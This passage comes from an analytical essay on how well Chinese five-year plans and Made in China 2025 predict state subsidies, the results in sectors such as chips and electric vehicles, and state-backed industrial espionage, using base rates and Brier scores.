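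The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. They measured different things over different periods, and the 12th plan is the only five-year plan for which both had Chinese data. Holz found no link between that plan and investment, while Cen and colleagues got their 15% by pooling it with two earlier plans. The two sides partly agree on subsidies, because Cen and colleagues found that Chinese subsidies went mostly to industries whose output was already growing.

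If Holz is right, someone who already knows which sectors have been booming learns little from the plan, and using it in 2015 to predict the next two years of investment would have made their forecast worse. If Cen and colleagues are right, the plan adds information, and a forecaster should raise the odds that a named sector will expand and that its foreign competitors will have trouble. Either way, the baseline has to include recent growth. The fair comparison for a designated industry is an undesignated one that was growing just as fast, and a lift calculated without that adjustment is probably too high.

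### Hindsight, secrecy, deadlines and new names

The easiest mistake is to start from the outcome. Holz lists successes that others credit to Chinese industrial policy, including Huawei's 5G equipment, high-speed trains, solar panels and shipbuilding. Anyone who starts with solar panels and works backwards will find a plan that mentions them. The Strategist's 5G example also starts from the outcome. Following every sector on the coding sheet, including agricultural machinery, guards against this mistake.

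Questions about secret actions are hard to settle correctly even when everyone knows what happened. Gil describes a contract on Tradesports, a betting exchange, about whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, the department declined to comment on intelligence grounds, and the exchange settled the contract as no. A question about espionage has the same problem. In practice it has to be about whether a named government or security firm will publicly accuse China, so the forecast is partly about what the accuser will do.

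Without a deadline, a forecast can make a plan look more predictive than it is, because the analyst can wait for a hit. In Holz's regressions, the industries that the State Council designated in 2010 show no faster investment growth in 2012–2015, but in one version of the test they do in 2015–2017. Without a deadline, an analyst could count that as a success, even though it came five to seven years after the designation. The base rate must also cover the same period as the forecast. If an action has a 20% chance of hitting an industry in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A forecaster who compares "it happened within five years" with the yearly base rate of 20% will find a lift of more than 3 where there is none.

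Governments also rewrite plans that draw criticism. In 2016, when foreign business groups objected to a technical road map for Made in China 2025, Chinese officials replied that it was "just a think tank exercise", according to an analyst quoted in WRAL's *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*. The programme became a central target of the March 2018 US trade report that opened the trade war, as MacroPolo's *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?* recounts, and Beijing began removing the name from official documents. Meng (2019), in *Beijing vows to upgrade country’s manufacturing in ‘two sessions’ conference*, noted that the premier's annual report left it out for the first time in three years. That year's science and technology budget rose 13.4% to 354 billion yuan.

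A coder who searched for the name "Made in China 2025" would have recorded the end of the designation while funding was still growing. South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on ‘Made in China’* describes a directive to local authorities that dropped the programme in name only. In 2023 China's leaders started calling the same push "new quality productive forces", according to The Asia Group's *A Scorecard for Made in China 2025* (2025). The coding sheet's sector and quantity fields guard against this error, as long as coders also keep a dated copy of each text. The next programme may be harder to find. A Chinese policy adviser told MNI, in *China To Stabilise Manufacturing's Share Of GDP*, that officials were likely to launch the successor to Made in China 2025 with less fanfare.

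## Forecasting subsidies: semiconductors and batteries

Subsidies should be the easiest kind of state action to predict from a planning document. China's planning law directs central money to the plan's tasks first, and researchers can check at least part of the spending against budgets and company accounts. Chinese planners favoured chips and electric-car batteries, and the state then subsidised both. People who trust the documents usually cite these two industries, but the examples look less impressive beside the other industries on the same lists.

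### This year's subsidy as a guide to next year's

Someone forecasting next year's subsidies can start from this year's. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026) presents a database built from the subsidy reports that China filed with the World Trade Organization (WTO) for 2001 to 2022. It contains 1,256 programmes, 260 of them central and 996 local. Central programmes have cost about 0.8% of GDP a year since 2008. That figure covers only grants, budget appropriations and interest discounts. It excludes tax breaks, which make up about 60% of central programmes, because China reports no amounts for them.

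A government reporting on itself may leave things out, so Xiang and colleagues checked the reports against other records. They searched a Chinese legal database and found 12 new tax breaks from 2021 that clearly fell under the WTO's rules, all of which China had reported. They also went through 3,559 mentions of Chinese subsidies in cases where US officials were considering tariffs to offset them. Excluding vague mentions, about 80% matched a programme in the database of reported subsidies. Export credits were the most common kind of support missing from it.

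The recorded average length of central programmes is 10.37 years, or about two five-year plans. The true average is longer, because some of these programmes were still running. About 80% last at least five years. If programmes ended at a steady rate, about 96% would survive from one year to the next, since 0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80. A forecaster could then give every running programme a 96% chance of surviving another year, without reading any plans, and expect a Brier score of about 0.04. Reading the plans could lower that score by at most about 0.04.

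So the plan adds little to a forecast of whether an existing subsidy will continue. It could still help forecast new programmes and how money is divided among industries, but most of the subsidy money that China reports does not go to the industries on the well-known strategic-sector lists. Agriculture received 46.6% of it, and construction came second. The average manufacturing programme had less than one-twentieth of the budget of the average agricultural programme. Research and technical services ranked among the largest categories by number of programmes but received 1.6% of the money, so counting programmes gives a very different picture from adding up the money.

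### Whether favoured industries got more

If Holz is right that planners follow growth, a designation adds little information beyond an industry's accounts. But Wu and colleagues found that high productivity did not improve an industry's chance of selection by a province, so an outsider could not have worked out the provincial lists from productivity figures. This is one sign that designations add more, although productivity is not the same as growth.

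Central subsidies last about two plans on average, but the extra output that Wu and colleagues measured faded after one plan. Forecasts of spending can therefore reach further ahead than forecasts of results.

*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a Rhodium Group report by Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), provides the most direct comparison of favoured and other industries, using government grants reported in the accounts of listed companies. The average grant rose by 80% between 2015 and 2023, slightly less than the economy grew. Firms outside the ten Made in China 2025 sectors, about two-thirds of listed companies, gained at least as much as firms inside them, so on this measure designation did not predict a larger increase in subsidies.

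Grants outgrew GDP in only two of the ten sectors, power equipment and information technology, which include electric-car batteries and chips. In six others grants rose more slowly than GDP, and in agricultural machinery and marine technology they did not rise at all. A forecaster who read the programme in 2015 and gave each sector an 80% chance of grants outgrowing GDP would have had a Brier score of (2 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.52, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Testing the programme on chips and batteries alone would make it look more predictive than it was, because they belong to the only two sectors where grants outgrew GDP.

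Grants are the most visible form of support, but other forms grew faster. Tax breaks for innovation grew by 28.8% a year between 2018 and 2022, nearly tripling. State investment through government funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Boullenois and colleagues think the tax breaks followed Made in China 2025 more closely than the grants did. But the main tax break they describe, an extra deduction for research spending, is open to any company in China outside a list of excluded sectors. If favoured industries gained more from it, that is probably because they do more research, which a forecaster could have seen in company accounts.

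Other evidence is more favourable to Made in China 2025. Boullenois and colleagues summarise a 2024 study, published by the economists' network CEPR, which found that the programme steered research subsidies to the firms it targeted, but with little gain in productivity or profit. This and the earlier finding could both be true if officials moved money into research grants and cut other grants to the same firms.

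To settle whether designating a sector as strategic improves subsidy forecasts, a researcher would predict each industry's subsidy from the previous year's subsidy and recent growth, then add the designation and see whether the errors shrank. The grant figures do not provide this test, but they suggest that the improvement would be small for most sectors.

### The chip fund

In 2014, a Chinese policy document was a good predictor of chip subsidies. That June the State Council issued a guideline for the industry that called for a national investment fund, and the government set up the fund in September. Made in China 2025, issued in May 2015, named chips as a priority but gave no date for further funding.

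| Round of the national chip fund | Date | Size | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | About $46 billion together with the second | Three months after the guideline |
| Second | October 2019 | (see first round) | Four years after Made in China 2025 |
| Third | May 2024 | $47.5 billion | Nine years after Made in China 2025 |

Blaugher and colleagues put the total raised by China's chip fund, known as the Big Fund, at more than 683 billion yuan ($94 billion) since 2014, which makes the third round about as large as the first two together. State-led investment in chips from all sources, including the fund, had passed $150 billion by 2024.

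A reader of Made in China 2025 could have predicted in 2015 that more money would come, but not when. The first two funding rounds came in 2014 and 2019, and a forecaster who assumed another five-year gap would have correctly predicted the third in 2024. Two gaps are little evidence, but they suggest a fourth round in 2029, an estimate a forecaster could adjust as news arrives.

The production goals fared much worse than the spending. *China's Big Fund*, a topic page from the Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES, links the fund to a goal of making 40% of the chips China uses by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The Green Book, the volume of sector targets published with Made in China 2025, gives 50% for 2020. Blaugher and colleagues treat that figure as a goal, although the book presents it as a projection. China reached 16.6% in 2020, far below both figures for that year, and about 30% by the end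 of 2025, on analysts' estimates.

Foreign export controls do not explain the failure in 2020, because the United States introduced its country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, almost two years after the deadline. Those controls probably slowed China afterwards. A sceptic in 2015 had better reasons for doubt. Chinese suppliers had 1.9% of the world's chip revenue in 2013, up from 0.2% ten years earlier, and Holz cites research on the government's repeated failed attempts to build a chip industry since the 1990s. Dan Kim and John VerWey, chip analysts quoted by Blaugher and colleagues, wrote that the Green Book's targets needed "highly questionable assumptions".

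A trend is a more cautious starting point for a forecast than a target. China went from making 16.6% of its own chips to 30% in five years, a gain of about 2.7 percentage points a year. At that pace it would make about 43% in 2030 and pass 50% two or three years later. This rate is rough because the 16.6% and 30% figures come from different analysts, who may have counted differently.

The money still brought China substantial gains. Chinese firms' share of world capacity for the older kinds of chips used in cars and household appliances rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, became the third-largest in the world by revenue in early 2024. A forecaster who predicted in 2015 that China would gain ground in older chips would have been right, but officials had published a different goal.

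The word "self-sufficiency" can make a forecast question ambiguous. Boullenois and colleagues found three meanings for it in the road map behind Made in China 2025: the market share of goods made in China, the share of goods that Chinese firms design and make, and the share of parts that are both made in China and under Chinese control. One executive told them that officials had "quietly told" companies that production inside China could count. A foreign-owned memory-chip factory in China would raise the figure under the first meaning but not under the second. Resolution criteria for a chip question need to state which meaning applies and which organisation's count will settle the question.

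### Electric vehicles and their batteries

China met its electric vehicle goals on time or early. The government began promoting electric vehicles in 2007 and named them a strategic emerging industry three years later. A 2012 State Council plan set a target of five million cumulative sales of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles by 2020, and Chinese manufacturers reached it that year. Made in China 2025 then set a target of three million Chinese-made vehicles sold annually by 2025, and manufacturers sold 3.5 million in 2021. Chinese brands had about 91% of the home market in 2024, above the 2025 target of 80%.

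The state gave manufacturers grants, cheap loans, and discounted land and electricity, and it gave buyers rebates, tax exemptions and faster registration. City governments bought electric buses and taxis. Chinese battery makers' biggest advantage was a rule that, between 2015 and 2019, limited the central subsidy to cars with batteries made in China. A tally of the grants they received would hardly reflect the rule's value.

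Forecasters also need to predict when subsidies will end. China's finance ministry had scheduled the national purchase subsidy for electric vehicles to stop in 2020, but extended it when the pandemic hit demand and ended it at the end of 2022. A forecast based on the original date would have been two years early. Other help for buyers, such as tax exemptions, continued, so a question about "the end of electric-vehicle subsidies" would have had no clear answer in January 2023.

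### Spending money and reaching goals

Chips and electric cars both got government money, but only one of them reached its goals. The table shows what happened to grants and goals in four of the ten sectors. Two of the four cases are what people expect, since one sector got money and succeeded and the other did neither.

| Sector | Average grant to listed firms, 2015–2023 (Boullenois and colleagues) | Goals (Blaugher and colleagues) |
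|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment, including batteries | Rose faster than GDP | Met most |
| Information technology, including chips | Rose faster than GDP | Missed the chip goals |
| Ships and offshore equipment | Did not rise | Met most |
| Agricultural machinery | Did not rise | Missed most |

The shipyards had received their subsidies earlier, an estimated 624 billion yuan between 2006 and 2013. The agricultural machinery industry's revenue was 260 billion yuan in 2024, against a goal of 800 billion for 2025. A designation does not guarantee even lasting support. Local governments first subsidised machine-tool makers, then moved on to robotics, and many of the toolmakers went bankrupt. Chinese firms had about a third of the domestic machine-tool market, against a goal of 80%.

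Firms can also divert subsidies from their intended purpose. Holz cites a study of large and medium-sized Chinese firms in which research subsidies crowded out the firms' own research spending and paid for some residential buildings.

Industry structure seems to explain the results better than the wording of the plan. Blaugher and colleagues found that China fell short where a few foreign companies held the essential know-how and entry was expensive, as in chips and airliners. It did well where foreign firms shared their technology or had not yet built a strong position, as in high-speed trains and electric cars. Boullenois and colleagues report a similar pattern and add that a large home market, often state-supported, helped. Both groups developed their explanations after the results were known, so the patterns may fit the past better than the future. The industries in the 15th plan offer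 a fair test. If the patterns hold, China should find it easier to lead in humanoid robots, where few companies are established, than to catch up in advanced chips.

### How the scorecards differ

Analysts who judged Made in China 2025 at its end reached quite different counts of successful sectors. Blaugher and colleagues counted about half as successes, writing for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, commissioned a report from Rhodium Group, in which Boullenois and colleagues scored each sector on four aims: importing less, relying less on foreign firms, competing abroad and leading in technology. They found that China did strongly on all four only in rail and electrical power equipment.

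According to Blaugher and colleagues, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China concluded that China had become a technological leader in shipbuilding, electric vehicles and electrical equipment but still depended heavily on foreign suppliers in the other seven sectors. The South China Morning Post assessed more than 260 individual targets and found that China had met 86% of them.

Assessments can draw opposite verdicts from the same facts. Boullenois and colleagues treat high-speed rail as a success because China had largely achieved self-sufficiency and technological leadership in it by 2015. Blaugher and colleagues mark it down because foreign sales made up 16% of the industry's total, short of the 40% goal. The two reports also disagree about agricultural machinery, where Boullenois and colleagues gave weight to Chinese gains in cheap machines while Blaugher and colleagues looked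 at expensive ones. Blaugher and colleagues include ships among the successes in their main text, but in an appendix they contrast their "mixed" view of advanced ships with a magazine's finding of success.

These differences would change a forecaster's score. Suppose someone had given every sector, or every target, a 60% chance of success in 2015. Their Brier score would be 0.32 if success means strong results on all four of Rhodium's aims, 0.30 by the European chamber's count of three leaders, 0.26 by the commission's count and 0.19 by the newspaper's. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for everything would score 0.25, so the forecaster would beat a coin toss only by the newspaper's count.

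None of the sponsors of the three reports would gain from a finding that Chinese state support was modest, because the two chambers' members compete with subsidised Chinese companies and the commission exists to look for threats. Boullenois and colleagues also surveyed the US Chamber's members, and 78% said that state support had increased strongly or moderately over the decade. Their answers are evidence of what competitors experience, but only weak evidence of how much the state spent. The finding that grants rose just as much outside the favoured sectors is more credible because it runs against the sponsor's interest.

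### Why the instrument is hard to forecast

A forecaster can be confident that the Chinese state will support chips in 2027 but have little idea how. The support listed in China's WTO reports amounts to 0.8% of GDP, less than half the 1.7% that Blaugher and colleagues give for all industrial policy spending in 2019. The rest reaches companies through channels that are harder to track, and officials keep opening new ones.

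Government guidance funds are the best-known form of subsidy. The state puts in some of the money and invites other investors to join, and the fund buys stakes in companies. The largest, the chip fund, became SMIC's third-largest shareholder in June 2026 (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). Officials usually announce the capital a fund has raised, which may take years to reach any company. Blaugher and colleagues include the chip fund's third round in total chip investment only on the condition that managers spend all of it. Forecasts of money raised and money spent therefore need different resolution dates.

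The newer funds are harder to classify:

- In June 2026 the memory-chip maker CXMT led a fund of 3.91 billion yuan. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* (2026), CXMT's subsidiary holds 30%, an investment fund of Shanghai's city government 20%, and an Alibaba affiliate 10.2%.
- In July the state-owned insurer China Life committed 4.999 billion yuan to a chip fund of 5 billion, as Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*, describes.
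- In October three listed chip companies joined state investors from Shanghai and the nearby city of Kunshan in a fund of 2.5 billion yuan. The amounts in 东方财富网's *三家科创板上市半导体公司+沪昆两地国资 组建25亿元私募股权投资基金* (2026) give the two state investors about 27%.

None of these is clearly a subsidy, meaning money on terms the market would not offer. A city fund with a 20% stake may want the same return as Alibaba. China Life is a state insurer investing policyholders' savings, not tax money, but *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) connects its fund with Beijing's calls for longer-term investment. A forecasting question limited to the Ministry of Finance and its own funds would miss all three.

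The sector that will receive state money is far easier to forecast than the details of the funding. Three new chip funds of at least 2.5 billion yuan, each with state money in it, appeared between June and October 2026. If they kept arriving at that rate, about seven would appear in 2027, and the chance of none would be below 1%. A cautious forecaster might put the chance of at least one at 97%, to allow for a change of policy. The same forecaster would have one case to go on when estimating whether an insurer will be the main investor in one of them.

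The plans did give some warning here. The US-China Business Council's *China's Industrial Policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan* lists "patient capital", investment that can wait years for a return, among the kinds of support in the plan that the legislature approved in March, four months before the China Life fund. But the more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing came out only on 15 September. It gives top priority to chip breakthroughs across the whole production chain, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). A forecaster who waited for that plan would have learned of the priority only after two of the three funds already existed.

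Cheap credit is larger and harder to measure. Outstanding loans to high-tech companies reached nearly 19 trillion yuan by the end of the 14th plan, according to China Daily (2025), about 28 times what the chip fund has raised. Companies have to repay loans, so only the discount on interest counts as a subsidy. If the banks charged one percentage point less than a commercial lender would, the discount would be worth about 190 billion yuan a year. Nobody outside the banks can measure the actual discount well, because the state controls most of the big lenders and influences the market rate.

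Government purchasing is even less visible in the subsidy figures. Chinese airlines, which are mostly state-owned, have bought no foreign regional jets since deliveries of a Chinese model began in 2015. That has kept the Chinese manufacturer in business without a payment that would be recorded as a grant. The 15th plan promises more purchases of Chinese innovations and a national technology insurance system, which would shift some of the risk of failure away from companies. The US-China Business Council, whose members are American companies that do business in China, concludes that state support is becoming harder to quantify and more entrenched.

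Since 2025 Beijing has also been trying to stop price wars. Years of support left China with far more capacity than its own buyers need, and most of its electric-car and battery companies lose money. Officials call this self-defeating competition "involution", and the 15th five-year plan is the first to address it. Regulators have pressed carmakers to stop selling below cost and to pay suppliers on time. The justice ministry has made unauthorised local subsidies a priority for new rules. In solar, another favoured industry, the industry ministry has guided the creation of a 3-billion-yuan fund that pays companies to leave by buying up inefficient plants that make polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels.

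Energy storage, which relies heavily on batteries, is one of six emerging industries in the US-China Business Council's table of the plan's priorities, but the finance ministry is phasing out the tax rebates that battery makers receive on their exports. A forecaster who read "energy storage" in the plan and predicted more support for batteries could be right about funds and state purchases but wrong about tax in the same year.

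## Forecasting espionage

Espionage leaves far less of a public record than subsidies do, yet analysts often claim to infer its targets directly from a five-year plan. A commentary in The Strategist argues that earlier Chinese plans favoured aerospace, healthcare, advanced manufacturing and chips, and that state-backed hackers then targeted the same four fields. *Here to stay*, a study of Chinese hacking by the Berlin think tank MERICS, reports that Western security firms and government agencies agree that the targets follow the plans. The best-known evidence is a 2013 report on one hacking group and a count of American prosecutions.

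### Four of seven and eight of ten

*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security firm Mandiant, traced break-ins at 141 organisations to a group it identified as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It concluded that the group had targeted at least four of China's seven strategic emerging industries, but did not say which four. But the victims came from 20 broad industries, including some that are not among the seven, such as legal services, mining and media.

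Mandiant found that the group most often hit information technology and aerospace, both of which fit the plan, followed by public administration. But Mandiant concluded that the group did not choose industries systematically and probably stole from a very wide range of them continuously. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into 17 new organisations in ten industries. It had been active since at least 2006, four years before the State Council named the seven industries.

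In an April 2019 speech, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Adam S. Hickey of the US Justice Department's National Security Division said that since 2015 the department had charged Chinese people and companies with trade-secret theft in at least eight of the ten Made in China 2025 sectors. It takes few cases to cover eight sectors. If cases fell on the ten sectors at random, 16 cases would on average touch about eight (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶) ≈ 8.1). Hickey did not say how many cases there were, or how many fell outside the ten sectors.

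In Senate testimony, Hickey's superior John C. Demers said that to find what the Chinese were after, senators need "look no further than" Made in China 2025 (*Statement of John C Demers*, 2018). But his examples included the steel industry and inbred corn seeds, which are not among the plan's ten sectors, and China's planners were trying to shrink steelmaking at the time.

The dates are a problem too. One of Hickey's main examples is the hacking of at least a dozen companies, several of which held information about a jet engine. Prosecutors announced charges over it in October 2018. But *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (Vanderlee 2022), a Mandiant analyst's testimony to Congress, dates what appears to be the same hacking to 2010–2015. Most of it therefore came before the State Council issued Made in China 2025, although aviation was already on the 2010 list as part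 of high-end equipment.

### A forecast published in advance

CrowdStrike, the security firm where Adam Meyers worked, offers a fairer test because it published its expectations for the 13th plan in early 2016, weeks before the legislature approved it. A graphic in its *Global Threat Report* linked 11 sectors to the plan: energy, technology, transport, government, defence, telecoms, finance, healthcare, manufacturing, media and agriculture. The graphic also defined 26 kinds of target, nine of which do not clearly fit any of the 11 sectors: universities, casinos, chemicals, dissidents, video games, mining, professional services, retail and shipping.

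Later reports of Chinese hacking covered most of the named sectors. Vanderlee describes intrusions in 2020 and early 2021 at defence, government, technology, transport, finance, pharmaceutical and energy organisations, and a 2019 operation inside a telecoms company. American charges from 2020 add manufacturing and media. Reported victims outside the named sectors include universities and video games (Vanderlee), Tibetans in exile (MERICS), and mining and consulting, which are on Hickey's list of victims of another group, APT10. Some of APT10's break-ins probably happened before 2016, which would mean the table overstates later hacking in both rows.

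| Sectors | Number | Later reports of Chinese hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by CrowdStrike | 11 | 10 (all but agriculture) | 91% |
| Left out | 9 | 5 (universities, dissidents, video games, mining, professional services) | 56% |

The lift is 0.91 / 0.56, or about 1.6. CrowdStrike gave no probabilities, but a forecaster who knew both rates in advance would have had a Brier score of 0.157 (lower is better), against 0.188 for one who gave all 20 sectors the overall rate of 75%. Even this modest gain is probably too large, because the table counts a sector as untouched if these few accounts don't mention it, and people who study Chinese hacking write less about casinos and shops than about defence companies. The lift would disappear if Chinese hackers broke into a casino, a chemical company, a retailer and a shipping line between 2016 and 2020, which is plausible.

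CrowdStrike's choice of sectors also depended less on the plan than it appears to. The graphic shows that 3 to 28 Chinese groups were already known to target each sector, so someone who had not read the plan could have named the same 11 sectors by predicting that hackers would continue as before.

CrowdStrike made one more specific prediction, that attacks would most likely increase in areas such as agriculture, healthcare and alternative energy. The healthcare prediction was easy to make, since CIO was already reporting a spike in healthcare breaches during 2015. Nobody has published counts by sector that would show whether the other two were right. The prediction for agriculture looks weakest, because none of these accounts mentions hacking of crop or livestock producers. American prosecutors had brought a case involving agricultural machinery by January 2020, according to The Washington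 Times (2020), but that is a different industry.

More recent growth figures don't follow the technology priorities closely either. CrowdStrike recorded a 150% rise in Chinese activity in 2024, with the steepest increases in finance, media, manufacturing and engineering, according to TechRadar's *Will Chinese cyberespionage be more aggressive in 2025* (2025). In 2025 Chinese activity rose by 38% overall and by 85% in logistics, which is close to the shipping sector left out in 2016 (CrowdStrike, 2026). Activity rose by only 30% in telecoms and 20% in financial services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions*, so their shares of the total fell.

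### What the best case data allow

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) contains the most complete list of attempted thefts from American companies. Compiled from court records, Justice Department announcements, security firms' reports and earlier collections, the list covers 164 publicly disclosed attempts between 1995 and 2024, of which 126 succeeded. China was the beneficiary in 129 attempts, or 79%.

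Their table of industries hit more than once contains 17 industries and 56 incidents. Semiconductors lead with 10, followed by plastics with 6 and paints with 5. Kao and Tadepalli did not compare the industries with Chinese plans, but a rough sorting is possible:

- Nine industries, with 33 incidents, broadly fit the seven strategic emerging industries. They are chips, pharmaceuticals, navigation equipment, communications equipment, cars, software, aircraft, aircraft engines and electronic medical devices.
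- Three, with 10 incidents, could go either way. They are plastics, organic chemicals and crops.
- Five, with 13 incidents, don't fit. They are paints, soft drinks, oil and gas extraction, oil refining and mobile phone services.

Between 59% and 77% of these incidents hit designated industries, which make up about 42% of China's industrial categories by the official count that Holz used. Designated industries therefore had about 2 to 4.6 times as many incidents per category as other industries. The low end is calculated as (0.59 / 0.42) / (0.41 / 0.58).

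This is evidence that designated industries attract more theft, but the exact figures are unreliable. They combine American industry codes with Chinese ones and leave out industries hit only once. They also include thefts from before 2010, when no such list existed, and some that benefited other countries. Kao and Tadepalli classify each theft by what the victim mainly sells, so a secret about can coatings taken from a drinks company would count under soft drinks.

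Many of the thieves weren't working for a state, so a forecaster of state espionage would leave their cases out. In one case, a manager at an American maker of irrigation equipment passed pricing information to a Chinese competitor. In another, a paint company's technical director downloaded formulas before leaving for a job at the Shanghai office of a Japanese rival.

Whether an industry makes dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, may be a simpler and better predictor of espionage than the plan. Kao and Tadepalli found that 88% of targeted industries make such goods, compared with 47% of industries in general. By the same arithmetic, a dual-use industry was about eight times as likely to be targeted as any other. That figure counts industries and the earlier one counts incidents, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a forecaster who already knows which goods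 have military uses would probably learn little more from the plan. In over half the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrow industry.

Calculating lift properly would require the start date of each theft, the technology taken, the person who ordered it and a list of comparable industries where no theft occurred. The start date matters because the median gap between the start of a theft and its public announcement is 2.2 years, so many of the cases announced in 2016 and 2017 must have begun before Made in China 2025 existed.

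In records of hacking alone, China's most common targets were state institutions, at 32%, according to MERICS. It used the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research consortium's database that attributes 240 attacks between 2005 and 2023 to China and 158 to Russia. A list of favoured industries doesn't help forecast which state institutions will be attacked next.

For those targets, a calendar of events may be more useful for forecasting than a government plan. MERICS describes how Chinese hackers scanned networks in Alaska in 2018 just before an Alaskan trade delegation left for China, and targeted the carmaker Daimler one day after it cut its profit forecast. These are selected examples, and nobody has counted the delegations that hackers ignored.

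### When the match is also the proof

MERICS calls a match between an attack and a government's known goals the weakest basis for attribution. Suppose investigators blame China for a break-in at a battery company partly because batteries are in its plans. If an analyst then counts the case as evidence that China hacks the industries in its plans, the reasoning is circular.

This has happened in the most cited evidence. Mandiant argued that APT1 was Unit 61398 partly because the group's victims matched the unit's mission. MERICS tries to avoid the problem by using only cases attributed to China by several security firms or by a democratic government that gave its reasons. But it also treats a match between targets and state priorities as support for state involvement, and cites Mandiant's finding about APT1 as an example.

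American prosecutors have reasoned similarly. Hickey and Demers both described the convictions of Sinovel, a Chinese company that stole wind-turbine technology, and of a scientist who stole genetically modified rice seeds. The Justice Department could not prove that the Chinese government had directed either theft, but both men held the government responsible, partly because the thefts were in "perfect consonance" with its economic policy. By that reasoning, a theft in a favoured industry counts as state action no matter who ordered it.

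Soon after Mandiant's report came out, the security analyst Jeffrey Carr made the related objection that five-year plans are far too general to identify a culprit. France, Germany and Russia also fund energy research and have engaged in industrial espionage, so the inclusion of energy in China's plan does not show that China was behind an attack on an energy company. Carr thought it more likely that professional hackers were stealing valuable secrets and selling them to companies and governments. His objection is strong against using plans to decide who carried out an attack, but weaker against using them to forecast attacks, because a company can prepare for theft without knowing who is behind it.

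Counts of prosecutions also depend on what prosecutors look for. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 and ended it in February 2022. Hickey said that when the attorney general announces priorities, "it matters to our decisions". In October 2019, The Washington Times counted ten new trade-secret cases against Chinese people or companies in a year, up from three the year before. The plans had not changed in between. Demers denied that trade policy had influenced the cases (Breaking Defense, *China Espionage Cases Not a Bargaining Chip in Trade*, 2019) and told another audience that most of them began with tips from companies (The Washington Times, 2019). If so, the mix of cases depends on which companies watch for theft, and the department was sending prosecutors to brief companies. Kao and Tadepalli also warn, citing two earlier studies, that prosecutions under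 the Economic Espionage Act are biased against ethnically Chinese defendants.

China denies the hacking and accuses the United States of the same thing. After Mandiant's report, a Chinese official cited a domestic study in which attacks from the United States "rank first" among those on China, according to ITPro's *Security group accuses Chinese military of hacking*. MERICS accepts that its data probably undercount attacks by democracies, including the United States. The undercount weakens comparisons between countries, but not between the industries that Chinese hackers attack.

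### The 2015 agreement

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. Made in China 2025, issued four months earlier, stayed in force, and China adopted its 13th Five-Year Plan the following March. A forecaster relying on these two plans would have expected hacking to hold steady or grow.

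Vanderlee reports that the Chinese cyber activity Mandiant observed fell by at least half between 2013 and 2016. The September 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets by hacking cannot fully explain the decline, which began earlier. China was also reorganising its army and intelligence agencies between 2014 and 2016, and American charges in 2014 appear to have ended APT1's operations. MERICS finds it unclear how much of the drop came from China keeping its promise and how much from a change of method. Prosecutors allege that a group called APT40 stole commercial secrets in October 2015, one month after the agreement.

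CrowdStrike handled this better than it handled the plan. In early 2016 it predicted that any drop in hacking would probably be temporary, and that the army's reorganisation would move work to civilian intelligence agencies and their contractors, who are harder to catch (Washington Free Beacon's *Security Firm Warns of New Chinese Cyber Attacks*). That is roughly what happened, as MERICS describes a considerable rise in the volume and sophistication of Chinese hacking since 2016, with the Ministry of State Security directing much of it.

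Later charges also produced pauses. Mandiant saw no new activity from APT10 for about two years after its members were charged in 2018. Charges against another group, APT41, were announced in September 2020, and it was active again by summer 2021. A twelve-month forecast should therefore give more weight to recent charges, agreements and reorganisations than to a five-year plan.

Spies can change their methods while pursuing the same target, so a forecasting question about "hacking" can miss later thefts. The jet-engine hacking ended in 2015, but American prosecutors alleged that an insider at an aerospace company helped steal turbine technology between 2016 and 2018.

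### Chips

Semiconductors are the best case for forecasting espionage from government plans, since they top Kao and Tadepalli's table and Chinese planners have wanted them for decades. They are also a poor test, because an industry that is always on the list gives forecasters no period without a designation for comparison.

The most useful case concerns memory chips, because the designation was narrow. Demers testified that in 2016 the Chinese government publicly made DRAM, a common kind of memory chip, a national priority and set up a company, Fujian Jinhua, to mass-produce it. According to the American charges, the Taiwanese company UMC then hired three employees of Micron, an American chipmaker, who took secrets worth up to $8.75 billion. UMC allegedly worked with Fujian Jinhua to make the chips. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, but an American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua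 in 2024. A forecast that "China will steal memory-chip technology" would count as correct if a charge is enough, but probably not if it requires the conviction of a Chinese state company.

Other cases are just as hard to classify:

- The Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, won a lawsuit over theft by a former employee, which it had described as a plot to get technology for the Chinese government, by MERICS's account.
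- A former chip executive went on trial in South Korea in 2023, accused of stealing Samsung's secrets to build a factory in China.
- SMIC hired engineers from Taiwan's TSMC on a large scale and at least doubled their pay. Hiring people is legal, even if they bring what they know with them.
- An investor owned by the Chinese government tried to buy the American company Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion, until the US president blocked the deal in 2017.

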